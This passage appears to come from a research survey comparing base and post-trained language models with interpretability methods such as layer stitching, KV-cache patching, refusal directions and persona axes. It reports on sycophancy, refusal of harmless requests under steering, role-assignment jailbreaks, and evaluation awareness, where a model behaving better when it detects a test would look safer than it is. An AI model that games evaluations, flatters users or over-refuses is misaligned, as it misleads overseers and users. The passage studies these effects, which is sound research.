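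Zhou checked several versions of this objection. Putting a model's own states back into it reproduced its output exactly, so the procedure adds no error. Rotating one model's states to line up with the other's hardly changed the interaction on held-out prompts (from 1.609 to 1.615). The interaction remained positive in all five pairs at every cut from 40% of the depth to the last layer, although the average fell from 1.67 to 0.34.

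The effect extends beyond the first disagreement in each answer, since disagreements picked at random from later on gave an interaction 56% as large. The effect also persisted when each model continued from its own earlier output instead of a shared text, with interactions of about 1.5 in both cases.

These controls make it unlikely that a simple rotation or a lucky choice of layer explains the interaction. Early and late layers could still have adapted to each other during tuning without any change in the information passing between them. The interaction would then be real but would reveal little about the model's concepts. Tuning does not always produce such a mismatch, since OpenMath2's late layers worked well on states from the base model.

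### Information that a model has but does not use

In November 2026, Laubrock studied how tuning affects a judgment with a clear right answer. Six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries. Laubrock compared the models' answers with those of linear probes trained on the models' internal states at the end of the prompt.

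The comparison uses a measure from psychology called sensitivity:

$$d'=\sqrt2\,z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, and $z$ converts this probability into a position on the normal curve. A sensitivity of 0 means performance at chance, and 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 76%. A negative value means that human texts tend to get higher "AI" scores than AI texts. A general preference for answering "human" does not affect sensitivity. The table gives results for the same plain prompt in both versions of each model.

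| Texts | Probes, median | Base models' answers, range | Post-trained models' answers, range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper passages | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The models' states contained the information, but the models mostly did not use it in their answers. The information was simple enough that classifiers based on word frequencies did as well as the probes or better. Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average drop across the six model families was 0.34, although individual results depended a good deal on the wording of the prompt. Many models also gave the same one-word answer to nearly every text, so their sensitivity reflects small differences in the probabilities behind that answer rather than whether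 the answer was right.

Three model families have public checkpoints from after each stage of post-training. Any drop in sensitivity usually came during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training added little to it. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2 went from −0.12 to −0.50 after supervised fine-tuning and was at −0.46 after DPO.

Laubrock then compared the states themselves before and after post-training. In OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, the states at the text's own tokens were nearly the same, with a similarity score of at least 0.97 out of 1, but similarity fell as low as 0.44 at the position where the answer forms. Gemma 3 was an exception, with similarity at the text's tokens as low as 0.42. The score tends to run high with so few texts.

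Probes gave more consistent evidence. When Laubrock trained a probe on one version of a model and applied it to the other, its sensitivity fell by at most 0.15 on average at the text's tokens, but by 0.7 to 1.9 at the answer position in the upper third of the network. The short chat messages were the best test of this, because many probes on the other texts already had the maximum score, which could hide a small change.

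### The change begins in early layers

The results so far are consistent with an output filter, because the answers changed but the text's representation hardly did. Layer stitching tests this by joining the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. If tuning only added a late filter, the upper layers should determine how the hybrid answers. The table shows the sensitivity of these hybrids on the textbook summaries, with the number of lower layers (out of 32) in parentheses.

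| Model | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base layers below, fine-tuned layers above | 0.59 (8) | −0.01 (16) |
| Fine-tuned layers below, base layers above | −0.50 (8) | −0.48 (6) |

The lower layers determined the result in both models. When only the bottom layers came from the fine-tuned model, the OLMo 2 hybrid did almost as badly as the fully fine-tuned OLMo 2, and the Apertus hybrid did worse than the fully fine-tuned Apertus, even though the base model supplied most of the network, including the entire output stage.

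Some hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models. The Apertus hybrid with eight fine-tuned layers did much worse than the fine-tuned model, while one with a single fine-tuned layer scored 0.73, better than either original. As a control, Laubrock stitched the same models together and tested them on judging whether factual statements were true, which fine-tuning had hardly changed. These hybrids' scores fell outside the originals' range by at most 0.08, so stitching does not damage the models in general. But the models judged those facts fairly well, whereas they were close to chance on authorship, where a small disturbance can easily reorder the texts. A better control would be a task on which the models scored near chance and fine-tuning had no effect.

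The short chat messages gave only partial support. Early layers from the base model removed most of the effect of fine-tuning, but eight fine-tuned layers were not enough to produce it, although sixteen were.

Early layers can change the answer without changing the representation of the text, because they also process the question and the cue for the answer. Laubrock tested this by swapping states between the base and fine-tuned models at chosen tokens. At layer 16, swapping the states at the text's tokens had no effect, while swapping those at the tokens after the text accounted for the whole difference between the models. Giving the fine-tuned Apertus the base model's states at those later tokens raised its score from −0.04 to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43.

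In the lower layers, the text's states carried none of the difference between the base and chat versions of OLMo 2. In Apertus, they carried 22% to 64% of it at most layers up to layer 12, depending on the layer and the direction of the exchange. The instruction before the text also carried part of the difference in both models. So for authorship, fine-tuning largely kept the representation of the text and changed how later tokens used it. That change began far below the output and is closer to selection than to an output filter.

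### Repairing answers about negated statements

Fine-tuning can also help a model use information that its answers did not previously reflect. Laubrock asked the same models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model. But the answers of OLMo 2's base model had a sensitivity of only 0.80, and those of Apertus's base model scored −0.88, meaning they tended to rank false statements above true ones. After supervised fine-tuning, sensitivity rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to the maximum of 4.54 for Apertus. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged these statements perfectly.

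When Laubrock applied a probe trained on statements without negation to negated statements in the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, it ranked them the wrong way round. The probe's direction apparently tracked whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After fine-tuning, a probe trained in the same way ranked the negated statements correctly, so the model's general direction for truth reflected negation at least to some extent.

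Stitching located the repair mainly in layers 9 to 16. In OLMo 2, the repair appeared first in the statement itself. Inserting the fine-tuned model's states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 was enough to produce 82% of the improvement Laubrock measured. The figure was 75% when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement even before the task is clear. The base model's upper layers gave much better answers as soon as they received these states, which is the opposite of what would be expected if the change were an output filter.

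The statement's states contributed less in the other models, producing at most 23% of the improvement in Apertus, 45% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. In all four models, the improvement came from the tokens after the statement from about the middle of the network onward. The Gemma results are less certain because the Gemma base models rarely gave either of the two expected answers.

### What 2,000 training examples can change

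The fine-tuning data may explain why one judgment improved and the other got worse. In OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, and none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. To test this explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgments of German news articles. Some runs used correct labels, and others used random ones.

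Correct labels raised sensitivity to 2.18 on the newspaper passages and 1.39 on the textbook summaries. With random labels, sensitivity stayed close to zero on both. But on the short chat messages, correct labels lowered sensitivity to −0.58, because some properties that indicate AI writing in news articles indicate human writing in chats.

A probe trained on news articles in the original base model made the same mistake and ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. Across individual messages, the fine-tuned model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.68 with this probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. At the text's own tokens, probes still transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss. Fine-tuning on a few examples had therefore connected the model's answer to information that the base model already represented, even where that information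 was misleading.

This is good evidence for selection in a narrow task, but it does not explain the original decline. Training on the same 20,000 conversations without the authorship judgments did not reproduce the effect of OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, which used about 940,000 conversations and updated all the weights. Laubrock's runs used LoRA and only one base model.

### Template tokens

Laubrock's main prompts were plain text and ended with a question and an answer cue. In an ordinary chat, the template tokens that end the user's turn and begin the assistant's take that position. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B were active mainly on template tokens. For 67% of the chat-only latents, template tokens accounted for at least a third of activations.

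To test whether the template tokens matter for the output, they ran the chat model's upper layers on a hybrid of layer-13 states, taken from the chat model at template tokens and from the base model everywhere else. The hybrid's KL divergence from the complete chat model was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the second to tenth tokens. This was as good as or slightly better than adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 highest-ranked latents, which had closed about half of the gap over those early tokens. The test leaves out the first token of the answer because the model predicts it from the last template token, where the hybrid already has the chat model's state.

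Much of the difference halfway up the network is thus concentrated at a handful of tokens, though a substantial part remains elsewhere. Some of this concentration is expected, because template tokens mean little to a model that has never trained on conversations. The two models would probably differ there even if chat tuning had changed nothing else. Laubrock's results suggest that position matters as well as the special tokens, because the change also appeared after the text when the prompt had no template.

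### Exchanging stored states

When a transformer writes an answer, it reuses stored results from earlier tokens instead of processing the whole conversation again for each new token. Every attention layer stores two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value, which make up the key-value cache. The key helps determine how much later tokens attend to the earlier token, and the value is the information they receive from it. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, exchanged these vectors between models to find out whether a trained behavior arises while a model processes the prompt or while it writes the answer.

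In one study, researchers started with three chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, rather than base models, and used LoRA to teach each of them twelve narrow behaviors. They then had the original model write answers using the tuned model's stored states, and vice versa. The results differed by type of behavior.

| Trained behavior | Original model with the tuned model's stored states | Tuned model with the original's stored states |
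|---|---|---|
| Conventions, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests | Usually shows the behavior | Usually loses it |
| Dispositions, such as giving harmful advice or endorsing false claims about geography | Often shows it | Usually loses it, in some cases only when the answer's own states are exchanged too |
| Skills, such as extracting records or transcribing Hungarian pronunciation | Mostly fails | Mostly keeps it |

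A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 7.2% of the time. The original model never did this on its own, but it did 4.8% of the time when given the tuned model's stored states for both the prompt and the answer. For conventions, the prompt's stored states were usually enough to reproduce the tuned model's behavior.

An output filter is therefore a poor description of the conventions and many of the dispositions, because the original model produced the behavior with its own weights once it had the altered states to work from. Loos and Eberle compare this to steering that the tuned model has learned to write into the prompt's states, which activates something the original model could already do. The skills mostly needed the tuned weights while the model was writing its response, but this alone does not make them filters, because the necessary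 changes could be in any layer.

Next, Loos and Eberle extended the exchange one token at a time. The output shifted sharply at a few tokens, mostly in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and the chat template. In Qwen3.5-4B, which had no system prompt, almost all of the shift for conventions and dispositions came from the nine template tokens just before the answer. These tokens are the same in every training example, which would make them a convenient place to store a change that should apply to every answer.

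How much a tuned model relied on its own stored states for the prompt depended on how it was trained. With the usual LoRA settings, the tuned Qwen2.5-7B stopped answering in German when it used the original model's stored states for the prompt. It still answered in German 64% of the time when trained at ten times the learning rate, and 86% at twenty times. When all the weights were updated at the original learning rate, it did so about 60% of the time. Chat tuning often updates all the weights and lasts much longer than these runs, so it may build the same behavior into both how the model processes the prompt and how it writes the answer.

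These hybrids mostly wrote normally. Where a language model graded their answers, it rated them about as coherent as the unmodified models' answers. The main exception was a task that turns sentences into formal structures, where 17% to 41% of the tuned models' answers collapsed into repetition when they used the original's stored states throughout. Failures on that task may therefore reflect a broken hybrid instead of a missing skill.

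### The first tokens of the answer

The last template token is also where the model predicts the first word of its answer, so a change that takes effect there should appear early in the response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that the KL divergence between safety-tuned models and their untuned counterparts is largely concentrated in the first few tokens. Researchers measure this by giving both models the same prompt $x$ and the same beginning of an answer, $y_{<k}$, and comparing their predictions for token $k$:

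$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(k)=\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $D_k$ is the set of examples with a token at position $k$. Minder and colleagues confirmed the pattern in Gemma 2 2B with their hybrid of base states and chat layers. The hybrid's divergence from the chat model was more than three times as large over the second to tenth tokens as over full responses.

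The base and chat models can differ most per token at the start of an answer even when most of the total difference lies in later tokens. If the first nine tokens of a 200-token answer each differ three times as much as the average token, they account for only about 14% of the total. When later tokens are compared, both models are given the same preceding text, as in Lin and colleagues' comparison of token rankings. Low divergence late in the answer therefore shows that the models continue the same text similarly, but not that both would have produced that text themselves.

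The concentration also depends on how developers train the model. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method that trains reasoning models to think through whether a request is safe. The trained model's divergence from the starting model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts, but low on general prompts.

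## Refusal, sycophancy and evaluation awareness before and after tuning

Base models refuse some harmful requests even without chat tuning, although refusals usually begin in the first words of an answer, where base and chat models differ most. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to their chat versions. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%.

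### Why base models refuse

The prompts were formatted as conversations with an assistant. In ordinary text, assistants often turn down harmful requests, so a base model that predicts such text well should refuse some of the time. ChatGPT transcripts in the pretraining data may also explain refusals by Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5. Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 because its data predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations when it refused.

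How often a base model refuses also depends heavily on the prompt. A comment on the post reports that Pythia 12B, which was also trained on text from before ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain dialogue format. When the prompt began with Vicuna's standard description of a helpful, detailed and polite assistant, Pythia refused all of them, although many of these refusals were claims of incompetence. Adding the description raised the refusal rate by more than chat tuning did in the other three models, without changing any weights. The selection account would predict this if the base model can already refuse and the context determines whether it does.

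### One refusal direction, in both models

To find out whether base and chat models refuse in the same way, researchers look for a refusal direction. They average a model's internal states over harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

$$r=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}(h)-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}(h)$$

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) credit Arditi and colleagues (2024) with finding that a single direction in a chat model's internal states largely controls refusal. Adding this direction to those states makes the model decline even harmless requests.

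Kissane and colleagues computed a refusal direction from each base model and another from its chat version, then added each to the base model's states. With either direction, the base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests and also began to refuse harmless ones. For Qwen and Gemma, the researchers conclude that tuning strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already built. The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear. The base model's own direction often made it say that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out, and the directions transferred less well between the base and chat versions.

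In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the transfer in the opposite direction, from the base model to tuned models. The table shows how many of 100 harmless requests each version of Llama-3.1-8B refused.

| Model | No steering | Steered with its own direction | Steered with the base model's direction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 1% | 59% | – |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 100% | 85% |
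| Meta's chat model | 0% | 100% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction has limited effect in tuned models. The 85% result for Tülu doesn't fit that conclusion well, although the base direction had little effect on either tuned model in their other tests and had low cosine similarity to both tuned directions. But Tülu's direction made Meta's chat model refuse 98% of the harmless requests. Different teams had tuned these two models on different data, yet their refusal directions had similar effects.

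A refusal direction from the chat model can work in the base model even if the base model's direction fails in the chat model. Suppose the base model refuses when its state extends at least 1 unit along a direction $u$. After tuning, the later layers respond instead to a new direction $w$, at right angles to $u$, and need 2 units. A chat vector with 1 unit along $u$ and 3 along $w$ then triggers refusal in both models, while a base vector with 1.5 units along $u$ triggers it only in the base model. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.32. If this is what happened in Meta's chat model, tuning reorganized refusal by connecting it to a new internal signal.

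Another possible explanation is that the base model's vector was too short to affect Meta's model, since Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length. Even in the base model, that vector produced refusals only 59% of the time. Repeating the test with longer vectors would help settle this.

### Several kinds of refusal

A model may decline a request because it is dangerous, because the model lacks information, or because the task requires a body. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of eleven such categories in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content rules and the other for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

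Steering along any of the eleven directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. Some led it to cite a policy, while others led it to ask for missing details or to deflect. Sparse autoencoder latents showed a similar structure, with a core set active across many kinds of refusal and others specific to one kind.

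*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compared how a Gemma model refuses harmful requests with how it refuses questions about itself. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were 75 degrees apart. Along the line that best separated them, harmful requests averaged 81, questions about the model averaged −78, and ordinary requests were near zero. The model therefore doesn't represent refusals and ordinary answers as opposite ends of one scale. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) used optimization to find several directions that affect refusal without disturbing one another, though those found later had weaker effects.

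These results make the comparison with base models harder to interpret. An average over harmful requests can mix several kinds of refusal, and the mixture may differ between models. LLaMA 1's direction produced claims of incompetence, which sound more like the refusals in Joad and colleagues' second cluster than like a safety refusal. Low similarity between a base and a chat direction could therefore mean that the two models refused for different reasons, even if tuning left the direction for each reason unchanged. None of the three studies tested this by computing a separate direction for each kind of refusal in a base model.

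Refusal therefore partly fits the selection account. The base models could already refuse, and tuning made an existing mechanism more active in Qwen and Gemma. The distinctions between kinds of harm are better candidates for reorganization, because Gemma's chat-specific latents for harmful instructions and stereotypes were nearly absent from its base model.

### Knowledge, truth and confidence

Du and colleagues ran similar comparisons for three other properties. To find where a model stores a fact, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They patched internal states from the true statement into the run on the false one, one layer and token at a time, and recorded where this pushed the answer toward "TRUE".

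The same main locations mattered in the base and tuned models. The maps for Llama-3.1-8B and Meta's chat version correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven data sets. The researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing them, which hides small differences.

They then patched states between the models. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. This is the opposite of the pattern for refusal. The tuned model could still use the base model's representation of a fact, but it had also developed a form that the base model could not use.

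The direction separating true from false statements changed least. A probe trained on the base model classified the chat model's states about as accurately as the chat model's own probe, to within 4 percentage points on six data sets. Steering with the base model's truth direction also flipped the chat model's answers about as effectively as steering with the chat model's own direction. The result may hold only for simple assertions, because the six data sets did not include the negated statements on which Laubrock found that fine-tuning had changed the direction.

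Du and colleagues examined whether entropy neurons explain why chat models are often more overconfident than their base models. These neurons sit in the last layer and can make a model more or less certain without changing which token it ranks first. The base and chat models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so the researchers concluded that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion is premature, because they compared the neurons' weights and not how strongly the neurons activate. In Lee and colleagues' toxicity experiment, the relevant neurons also kept nearly the same weights, but their activations fell.

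### Separating the user's opinion from the answer

A sycophantic model gives the right answer when asked directly but a wrong one when the user suggests it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, from September 2026, shows which parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produce this switch. These parts are hard to identify because a component can affect the final answer either by carrying the user's opinion or by retrieving whatever answer the model is about to give.

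Three versions of each multiple-choice question separated these roles. In the plain version, the model correctly chose, for example, option D, helium. In the second, the user said they believed the answer was B, hydrogen, and the model agreed. The third contained no user opinion but swapped the two options' labels, making B correct. The model answered B in both altered versions, but only its answer to the second was sycophantic.

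They then took the output of one attention head at a time from the plain version and inserted it into each altered version, at the last token of the prompt. If $\Delta$ is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, the effect of a head is

$$\bar\Delta=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. Heads that mattered in both altered versions retrieve answers, while those that mattered only when the user had stated an opinion carry that opinion.

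Opinion heads act in earlier layers than retrieval heads. The user's opinion begins to affect the last token around layer 12, while the model retrieves its answer from layer 17 onward. Patching the four strongest opinion heads lowered the rate of agreement to 13.5% on questions where the model had always agreed with the user. These heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred option rather than the answer itself. Moving an opinion head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as moving a retrieval head's output did.

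### The same heads in the base model

The researchers then compared Llama-3.1-8B with its chat version, head by head.

| | Opinion heads | Retrieval heads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between effects in the two models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of chat effects against base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |

The ten strongest retrieval heads had almost the same average effect in the two models (0.118 and 0.117). The ten strongest opinion heads in the chat model averaged 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Choosing the heads that were strongest after tuning favors those that happened to grow, so the slope of 1.33 across all early heads may be a fairer summary than this doubling.

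For a base model, "I" has no settled referent in a conversation, so the researchers replaced the user's opinion with the bare statement "The answer is (B)." They used this wording for both models, but only the chat model's prompt had a chat template. The base model therefore had a mechanism for following an assertion in the text, which helps predict how a document continues. Tuning strengthened that mechanism in a setting where following the assertion means agreeing with a mistaken user, which closely fits the selection account.

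### Claims and objections

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) finds the same early origin in thirteen base and tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic. Most of those studies counted how often an answer changed, which depends on both how strongly a claim affects the model and how firmly the model holds its answer.

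Yao and colleagues separately measure the gap, which is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one in log-probability, and the push, which is how much of that lead the claim removes. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. For example, suppose a base model has a gap of 1 and a push of 1.5, while its chat version has a gap of 4 and a push of 3. The base model changes its answer and the chat model doesn't, even though the push is twice as large for the chat model.

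Every base model tested gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. The tuned models ranked the sources in the same order, but post-training changed how much weight they gave each source and made them less likely to change their answers.

After each model answered, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models largely kept their answers, while every tuned model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. When the objection named an alternative, most tuned models abandoned firmly held answers almost as often as loosely held ones, although a model weighing evidence should have kept more of the firmly held ones.

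The attention-head study also found a separate mechanism for such objections. Only four of the ten strongest heads for a bare "Are you sure?" were also among the ten strongest for a stated opinion. Several of the others encoded the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. If base models lack this mechanism, giving way to an objection would be a case of reorganization. But the study compared the base and chat models only for stated opinions, so the mechanism may have existed before tuning. The behavioral evidence is also mixed. Yao and colleagues cite another study in which base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time.

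### Preference training and sycophancy

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three models with public checkpoints from every training stage. One benchmark counts how often a model drops a correct answer after increasingly forceful rebuttals. Another counts how often it adopts the user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. The third measures flattery and avoidance in personal advice. Higher scores in the table mean more sycophancy.

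| Benchmark | Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
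| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues emphasize that every model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. This comparison sometimes understates the effect of preference training because it includes the base model's sycophancy. On the opinion benchmark, Tülu's score rose by 19.9 points from the base model to the end of preference training, and 7.2 of those points, more than a third, came from preference training. For advice, however, nearly all of the rise came from supervised fine-tuning.

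Yang and colleagues' rebuttal scores seem to contradict Yao and colleagues' results, because the base models changed their answers most often. But the two tests differ considerably, since Yang and colleagues' rebuttals escalate to arguments and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues' plain objection offers neither a reason nor an alternative. A base model may also change its answer because it only slightly favored that answer over the alternatives, and Yang and colleagues' benchmark doesn't measure that margin.

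Yang and colleagues also looked for sources of sycophancy in the training data. In each final model, they found a direction that could make the model more or less sycophantic, and they measured how strongly each data set activated it. In every model, the four data sets that activated it most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with other research. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes work on OLMo 2 in which supervised fine-tuning largely established the directions for following a cue.

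### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves better during tests will look safer than it is. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tracked how this ability is represented across the public checkpoints of OLMo 3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. They wrote sixteen pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model seemed to be talking to a real user or an evaluator, then averaged the differences between the model's internal states on the two versions.

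The resulting direction separated benchmark questions from real user requests at every stage, including in the base models, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. The first stage of tuning, supervised fine-tuning, changed the direction most. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity to the later ones of 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger, while the directions from supervised fine-tuning onward had similarities of at least 0.998 to one another.

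Some of the initial turn may come from the template, because the researchers read the state at the last token of a prompt in chat format, a format unfamiliar to a base model. It is also unclear how much the base model's direction relates to the model itself. Predicting text about evaluators and users requires distinguishing between them, and a base model could do that without applying the distinction to its own situation.

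The researchers also had another model judge whether the answers to 1,000 prompts from an honesty test contained any sign of evaluation awareness.

| Stage | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

These rates rose with supervised fine-tuning, as did the probe's accuracy. In the larger model, the rate rose again between DPO and the final model while the direction stayed the same, so a stable representation can accompany quite different behavior. The direction also poorly predicted which individual prompts would lead the models to mention tests, with correlations below 0.19. Adding the direction did make the models mention tests more often. This effect grew at every stage of training for the 7-billion-parameter model. For the larger model, it was strongest at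 the base stage, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that it grew at every stage.

In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) measured how often the 32-billion-parameter model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test, using 444 prompts that were mostly harmful requests. At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the base model's reasoning did. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after DPO, and then rose by about half during reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Heidari and colleagues saw no fall after DPO in the same model, perhaps because they used different prompts.

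The training data explains the first rise. On prompts that appeared in both the supervised and DPO data, 21% of the supervised answers mentioned a possible test. DeepSeek-R1 generated those answers, so OLMo was partly imitating its remarks. The fall after DPO is harder to explain, because such remarks appeared in 8% of the preferred answers and only 1.6% of the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned from the many preferred answers without them. But DPO rewards the difference between preferred and rejected answers, which should have pushed the rate up.

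Most of the direction that represents evaluation existed before tuning, which fits the selection account reasonably well. The habit of remarking on tests came mainly from later training, and the direction alone doesn't explain how often a model does this.

### Stronger, weaker or new

In all three behaviors, tuning mostly used something the base model already had. Where researchers could separate the tuning stages, supervised fine-tuning often made the largest change. The clearest candidates for something new are the refusal signal in Meta's chat model and the tendency to give way to an objection that comes with no argument. Both need further tests to establish that they are cases of reorganization.

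Tuning also strengthened unwanted mechanisms. The attention heads that carry a user's opinion became more influential, and OLMo 3 became more likely to say that it might be in a test. An auditor who looks only for concepts new to the chat model would miss the opinion heads, because most of the strongest were already among the strongest in the base model.

Tuning sometimes weakens a mechanism already present in the base model or even reverses its effect. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) had base and chat models classify nouns as living or nonliving and repeated each noun four times. Repetition made all seven base models more confident in the right answer, regardless of how many other words came in between. In most of the chat models, the benefit was smaller and faded as more words intervened. Among Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the benefit stayed about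 the same across base models but shrank with size in the chat models, and in the largest chat model repetition lowered confidence in the right answer. Disabling attention heads that attend to earlier occurrences of a word sharply reduced the benefit only in the base models. Tuning had apparently made the chat models stop relying on those heads for this task, even though the task doesn't involve an assistant's manners or values.

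## The assistant persona and its values in base and chat models

To a user, refusals, flattery and remarks about being tested all look like habits of one character, the Assistant. A base model can also write as the Assistant, or as a pirate, doctor or villain, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires predicting what different people would write. Chat tuning makes the Assistant the default character. It is harder to tell whether tuning also gave the Assistant new values or only selected a helpful, cautious character that the base model could already portray.

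### A map of 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how the Assistant relates to other characters in three chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to help list 275 roles, from editor and consultant to jester, ghost and hive. For each role, they wrote five system prompts telling the chat model to play it, and under each prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. A judge model sorted the 1,200 answers for each role by whether the chat model fully played the role, partly played it while still presenting itself as an AI, or did not play it.

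For each role, the researchers averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over every token of the answers in which the model played that role. They averaged full and partial performances separately, which gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors differed most.

The first component was similar in all three models, with the roles' positions on it correlating above 0.92 between models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants were at the other. When the models answered without a role, their average state was almost at the consultants' end, at most 3% of the full range away. On the other leading components, this average was well inside the range.

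Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average state in ordinary answers minus the average of the $R$ fully played role vectors:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{default}}-\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}h_r$$

At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71.

Steering the chat models away from the Assistant along this axis made them more likely to adopt other personas. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named the company that built it, but after steering it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Steering the models toward the Assistant weakened jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful role, which produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time without steering.

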